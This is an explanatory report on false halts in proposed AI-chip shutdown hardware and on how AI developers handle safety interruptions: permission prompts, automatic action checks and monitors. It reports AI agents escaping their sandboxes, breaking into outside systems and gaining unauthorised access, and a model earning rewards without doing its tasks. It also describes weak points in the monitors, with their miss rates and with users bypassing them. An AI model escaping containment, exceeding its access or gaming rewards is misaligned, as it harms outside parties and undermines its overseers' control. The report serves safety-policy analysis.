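A false halt could start inside a chip, at the authoriser or anywhere between them. The cause determines how many chips stop and who can end the halt.

| Cause | Chips affected | Who could end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty security block | One | The operator, with a spare |
| Lost contact with the authoriser | Possibly a whole site | The operator or the network company |
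| Lost or wrongly retired key | All chips that rely on the key | The authoriser, if a copy survives |
| Firmware error | All chips with the faulty version | The chip maker |
| Mistaken refusal or stop order | All chips it covers | The authoriser |
| Misread workload | Those running the job | Whoever reviews the case |

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, or a billion blocks. Over a 30-day month, that gives 30 billion block-days. For the developer to average less than one false lock a month, each block's daily chance of locking falsely must be below about 3 in 100 billion, which is about one false lock per block every 80 million years. A guarantee processor could meet the same target with a daily chance of about 3 in 10 million, because each chip would have only one.

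The target is stricter than the operator needs. At the failure rate given earlier, one per GPU every 80,000 hours, the developer already loses about 900 chips a month to ordinary faults. Nine false locks a month would add 1% to those losses, and would allow each block a 3 in 10 billion chance of causing a false lock each day. Engineers would swap in a spare, as they do after other failures. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects the methods that work for other ready-made circuits to limit the risk.

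A faulty block might also do harm without halting anything. If it controlled addition, the chip could return wrong numbers for a while, and the training run could continue with them. Operators would want an immediate alert when a block locks.

Spares don't help if the same fault locks them too. In Petrie's design, a small controller on the chip could collect the random numbers and deliver the licences. If a firmware update broke that function, every chip with the update would run out of allowance at about the same time. Updating a few machines first would expose many such errors, but no update could fix a flaw in the blocks' wiring.

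The chips also depend on the same authoriser. Petrie assumes about two licences per block per day, which is two billion a day for this developer, or 23,000 a second. If the authoriser lost every copy of its secret key, the chips would stop permanently, so he recommends keeping several backups in different places. If the authoriser retired an old key without noticing that some chips still depended on it, those chips would stop until it brought the key back.

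Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence, so that no single party controls the chips. The number of approvals required would greatly affect how often the chips halt falsely. Suppose five governments sign licences and each independently misses one renewal in 1,000. If all five must sign, a daily renewal will fail about once in 200 days. If any three are enough, it will fail about once in 270,000 years. Real governments would not miss renewals independently, especially during a diplomatic dispute, but requiring unanimity would still let any one of them stop the chips.

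### Licence length

If a chip holds seven days' allowance and the authoriser tops it up daily, the chip can run through any outage of up to six days, because it always has at least that much left when contact fails. But if the authoriser decides to stop the chip just after a renewal, the chip may run for another seven days.

| Full allowance | Renewal | Outage the chip can always survive | Longest wait for a stop |
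|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | Hourly | 23 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days | Daily | 6 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | Weekly | 23 days | 30 days |

Petrie favours licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite or carry licences to the site on a storage device. A week's delay before shutdown may be acceptable for stolen chips, but it would be far too long if an AI system were already attacking other people's computers.

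The figures in the table also depend on how the chips run. Petrie's allowance is measured in operations, so a chip that runs more operations than the authoriser expected will use up seven days' worth sooner, while an idle chip can keep its allowance for weeks. A chip that loses power during an outage also loses its allowance. An operator who expected to keep running for six days without contact would have to keep the spare chips switched on and licensed throughout.

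An alarm could give engineers time to act before a trip, as the "high" level does in a process plant. If renewals normally kept the allowance above six days, an alarm at five would alert them to a failure while they still had five days to fix it. Operators could also give a few unimportant chips shorter licences, so that a fault in the renewal system would stop those first.

### Detectors that misread a workload

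Some proposals would let a chip or data centre keep running unless a detector found forbidden work. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of permitted jobs, or 500 out of 10,000. If another ten jobs are forbidden and it catches 95% of them, about 1 flag in 54 will be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct.

Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Accuracy combines false alarms with missed cases, so the share of other jobs wrongly flagged was not necessarily 5%. The classifiers separated AI training from other computing, but in a data centre that mostly trains AI models, the harder task would be to separate permitted training from forbidden training, which can look much the same from outside.

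Power consumption alone is a cruder sign of AI training, because a climate simulation or a study of molecules can also draw a lot of electricity for days. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power-based detection mistakes such work for AI training, and thinks regulators need those error rates before they rely on the method.

A regulator could reduce the harm from false flags by having someone check each flagged job while it continued to run, much as the students in the chemical-plant experiment checked containers before rejecting them. Checking 500 innocent jobs would still take a large staff, but automatically halting each one would probably make the system intolerable.

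### Kill signals, dead-man switches and a missing limit

A kill signal avoids false halts caused by lost contact, but it fails if the command does not arrive. A command that arrives could stop a data centre within minutes, whereas a seven-day licence might take a week.

An operator can also secretly block a kill signal more easily than a dead-man switch, because outsiders may not notice until the authority sends a stop order or holds a drill. With a dead-man switch, the operator needs valid licences every few days or has to alter the chips, which takes more effort than blocking a signal and may leave evidence. Regular test messages that the data centre had to acknowledge would narrow this difference, but a lost acknowledgement could then cause a false alarm.

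A signed stop order could be combined with a licence that lasts several weeks. The order could halt connected chips quickly, and the licence's expiry could stop any chips the order did not reach. This combination would cause fewer accidental halts than a one-day licence, although a mistaken stop order would take effect just as quickly as a correct one.

Designers would need to know how many false halts are acceptable before choosing among these options. Petrie states no such rate, and Ansari mentions none in comparing the designs, although IEC 61511 requires one for process plants. AI chips would also need a limit on the total time lost to false halts, since some halts last much longer than others. If a regulator allowed false halts to take up 0.1% of the year, or 8.8 hours, an operator could have five 90-minute halts each year, but a two-day halt only about once in five and a half years.

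### The dispute over shutdown hardware

Advocates of tamper-resistant hardware note that chips often end up where regulators cannot see them. Petrie, who regards direct physical control of data centres as the simplest form of governance, attributes this to commercial and strategic pressures. A built-in off-switch would still work in such places, and it would be useful if researchers suddenly found that a common way of building AI was dangerous.

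Ansari argues that defeating the hardware should cost companies more than complying, and that a government's tampering with its own chips should leave evidence inspectors could find, but that the hardware need not be impossible to defeat. Like strict control of bypasses in a process plant, this approach does not change the operator's losses from false halts. A device that often halts chips by mistake would therefore need stronger protection to deter the same company.

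Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, rejected the idea in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company pointed out that its graphics processors also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Its chief security officer, David Reber, called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025).

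The concern about hackers is reasonable, because a licensing service would be a single target whose failure could stop many chips. Petrie accepts this risk and proposes backup keys and longer licences to reduce it. The objection about medical scanners is weaker against his design, which is for AI accelerators and could exclude other products. Nvidia also says the controls could disable a processor without the user's knowledge or consent, but a buyer could know about a chip licence from the start.

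Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers. Its post followed a Chinese regulator's summons over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, chiefly the United States, power over everyone else's computing. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, cannot remotely switch off a country's nuclear plants.

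Mistaken halts would make that distrust worse. A government whose chips stopped during a trade dispute might not believe that a failed licence server was the cause, and it could order its engineers to remove the lock from every chip in the country. Sharing control among several governments might help, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

### Chip-security bills in Congress

The main US bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and it calls for checks on where exported AI chips are, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. In December 2026 he conceded to a Senate committee that smuggling had occurred but denied that Nvidia knowingly took part,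 according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the White House had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still considering it in early December. The head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

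News accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act would require of chip makers. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a release from supporters in Congress, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee chose a lighter version, which does not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Bill text from the House Select Committee on the CCP defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include an off-switch, but neither news account says chip makers would have to install one.

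Location checks can also fail by mistake. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy, and each extra 10 milliseconds adds about 1,500 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. Ansari describes a proposal called region locking, which disables functions on a chip if nobody can verify its location, so a congested network could disable functions on a chip that had not moved.

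Under amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, a failed check would have a milder consequence. The Commerce Department could require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, but it would first have to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. The chip could keep working in the meantime, so the operator would have much less reason to disable the check.

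Nvidia has meanwhile accepted some location checks. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed the penalties for non-compliance, so it is unclear what would happen to a customer after a false location reading.

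## How AI developers and users have treated interruptions so far

AI chips do not yet have off-switches that could annoy their owners, but software already interrupts AI systems many times a day. The most familiar example is the permission prompt in a coding agent, a program that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. These prompts are mostly unnecessary, and users can switch them off. AI developers have also imposed rare stops on themselves, halting some of their own training for days or weeks in 2026.

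### Permission prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. The prompt worked as an interlock, because the program could not proceed until the user agreed. It appeared before ordinary commands as well as risky ones, so most prompts were unnecessary.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt closely might approve just as many. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but people can dislike a plan without thinking it dangerous.

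An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The decline resembles the cry-wolf effect found in laboratories, though tiredness or boredom could also explain it.

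The testers may have been less careful than real users because none of their own code was at risk, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also about to replace the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the check blocked in those sessions, so the 89% figure alone doesn't show how well the check tells dangerous commands from harmless ones.

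### Users who switched the prompts off

Many users had stopped seeing most of the prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. It also found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules almost as broad. These could be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule had a broad one, or shares of only the users with a rule, in which case about 24% of all active users had a broad one.

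A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. A third of drivers in the 1975 survey had a disabled seat-belt interlock, but they or their mechanics had to tamper with the car, whereas Anthropic provides the bypass as a setting. Anthropic does not say how many of the sessions started in this mode ran in an isolated environment, where skipping the prompts is less risky.

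In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the program approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. Part of the shift may reflect people adjusting a default setting, according to the study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted the program more, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. Some had apparently moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

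According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the automatic check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. This motive is close to the one this report is about, but the account is a customer's story in a product announcement and includes no figure for how many engineers had done so. It also concerns unnecessary approval requests, which users could switch off without breaking a law or altering hardware.

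### Fewer prompts and their cost in missed dangers

Anthropic first tried to reduce permission prompts with a sandbox, an enclosed area of the computer where the agent can work freely but cannot reach anything outside. It found that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its own use. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the internet break the isolation.

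The later automatic check, called auto mode, uses a second AI model to evaluate the agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. Other actions go through a fast filter that tends to block. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again with more careful reasoning to decide whether to block it.

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and measures it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work. It defines the false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through, and measures it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it did not belong.

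| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look cut false stops by about 95%, but it made misses about 2.6 times as common among the real cases and 3.2 times as common among the artificial ones. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

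If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (a figure invented for illustration), about 1 in 92 blocks would be correct with the fast filter alone, and about 1 in 6 with both stages. Users would therefore have much more reason to take a block from the two-stage system seriously.

The less sensitive check could also catch more dangers in practice because, as with the caretaker's gas detector, a small amount of bypassing can cancel the advantage of the more sensitive design. The fast filter alone catches 93.4% of the real dangerous actions, and the two stages together catch 83%. But if the filter's extra false stops drove more than about 11% of users' work into the mode that skips all checks, the two-stage version would catch more overall. A quarter of sessions already started in that mode, so a shift of this size is easy to imagine.

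Anthropic also made each false stop less disruptive. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. The program stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every false block ended the session, even a false-block rate of 0.4% would give a task with 200 checked actions a 55% chance of ending by mistake.

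These are the company's own measurements, and an outside test produced much worse results. According to a second-hand summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check missed 81% of the risky actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones among the 253 tested. The testers had made many of the instructions deliberately vague, so these rates probably do not apply to ordinary work. They do suggest the check has trouble when it is unclear what the user has authorised. Anthropic found the same problem in most of the misses it examined.

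Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. While it is on, auto mode suspends the broadest rules users wrote to avoid prompts, which restores some of the checks they had removed. Users can still choose another mode.

### Monitors that stop legitimate work

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has also built monitors that sometimes interrupt harmless work. In July 2026, it described one that reviews the whole course of an agent's task and can pause the session for the user to look at. OpenAI called the first version of these safeguards "deliberately conservative" and continued to tune it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited internal access to the model, but that is a short time to judge protection against a rare event.

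OpenAI expected the safeguards on Astra, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, to cause more false stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the monitors may stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and says the company will recalibrate them. A user of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may be able to review a paused action and continue, perhaps losing only a minute. A task that reaches the model through another company's software will stop, so a false alarm could lose that customer a night's work.

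OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not say how many harmless requests Astra also refused. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much the improvement increased needless refusals, or whether later tuning weakens detection.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped some of its work in response. Anthropic then searched its records, found that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and paused some of its work.

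| Developer and time | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |

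Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. A training environment supplies the tasks and the scoring.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Two weeks equals 224 of the 1.5-hour halts in the Solar Open records. However, OpenAI says the summer pause did not halt all research, so the company could use some of its computers for other work.

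Anthropic had accepted other delays before the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview because the model had begun to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system around them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs.

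OpenAI paused training in September after another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company set teams of agents to look for other ways a model could escape and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, so outsiders had to take its word for how long the pause lasted.

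The pauses are evidence that AI developers will sometimes give up computing time for safety. In the earlier cost comparison, the developer's own share of the possible loss was evidently large enough to matter. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, as well as harm to other people.

But the companies were responding to real escapes, and they decided for themselves what to stop, which work to exempt and when to restart. A regulator's mistaken halt would differ on all these points. A company that accepts one 11-day pause after a security failure might react very differently to a false halt every month, especially if it had to wait for someone else's permission to restart.

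Public pressure may also have contributed to Anthropic's decision to pause. The office of US Representative Casar notes in a letter that Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for about three months. The company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done without public scrutiny.

### Competition between developers

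A company that pauses alone risks falling behind. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Both companies were preparing to go public. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training, a narrower step than pausing its most capable models.

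Anthropic distinguishes between a company's own decisions to put safety ahead of speed and industry-wide coordination to prevent a race to the bottom, and it wants a verifiable system for that coordination. By the same reasoning, a false halt that stopped every large developer for two days would do less competitive damage to each of them than a halt affecting only one firm would do to that firm. If chip licences failed at different times for different companies, those affected would have another reason to complain or to look for a way around the licences.

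Developers seem more willing to accept a constant overhead than a complete stop. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. In the earlier example, 12 false halts a year, each with a two-day wait for permission, took up less than 7% of the year. The first figure measures computing and the second measures time, so they aren't directly comparable, but a company can plan for a constant overhead and keep releasing models.

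### Dismissed alerts and a safeguard left off

OpenAI's new procedure for serious alerts puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue training. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, the procedure calls for an immediate pause (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). If they recognise a false alarm in time, they lose half an hour at most and the training run is not interrupted.

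The procedure depends on staff not calling an alert false just because they want to keep working. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more precise. The company does not say whether earlier false alarms had made the reviewers sceptical. The reviewers had a heavy workload because new environments were arriving faster than the system could vet them.

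OpenAI had a similar experience before the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI, after a genuine alert about an evaluation on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's account does not mention previous false alarms, so the incident is evidence that people can misjudge a real warning, but not that earlier false alarms lead them to do so.

Anthropic also left a safeguard off for much longer, apparently for a different reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rated the company's models. A setting that the company meant only for internal use had disabled them. About 50,000 people had access. Staff later reviewed the most suspicious conversations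 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The case is closer to a maintenance bypass that a technician forgets to remove, as nothing in that account suggests that the filters had caused too many false alarms. The setting also switched off the record of flagged conversations, just as isolating AWS on the locomotive Tangmere disabled a second system that had caused no trouble. With neither the filters nor the log working, Anthropic had no routine way to notice the gap, and it concluded that other problems of the same kind had become more likely.
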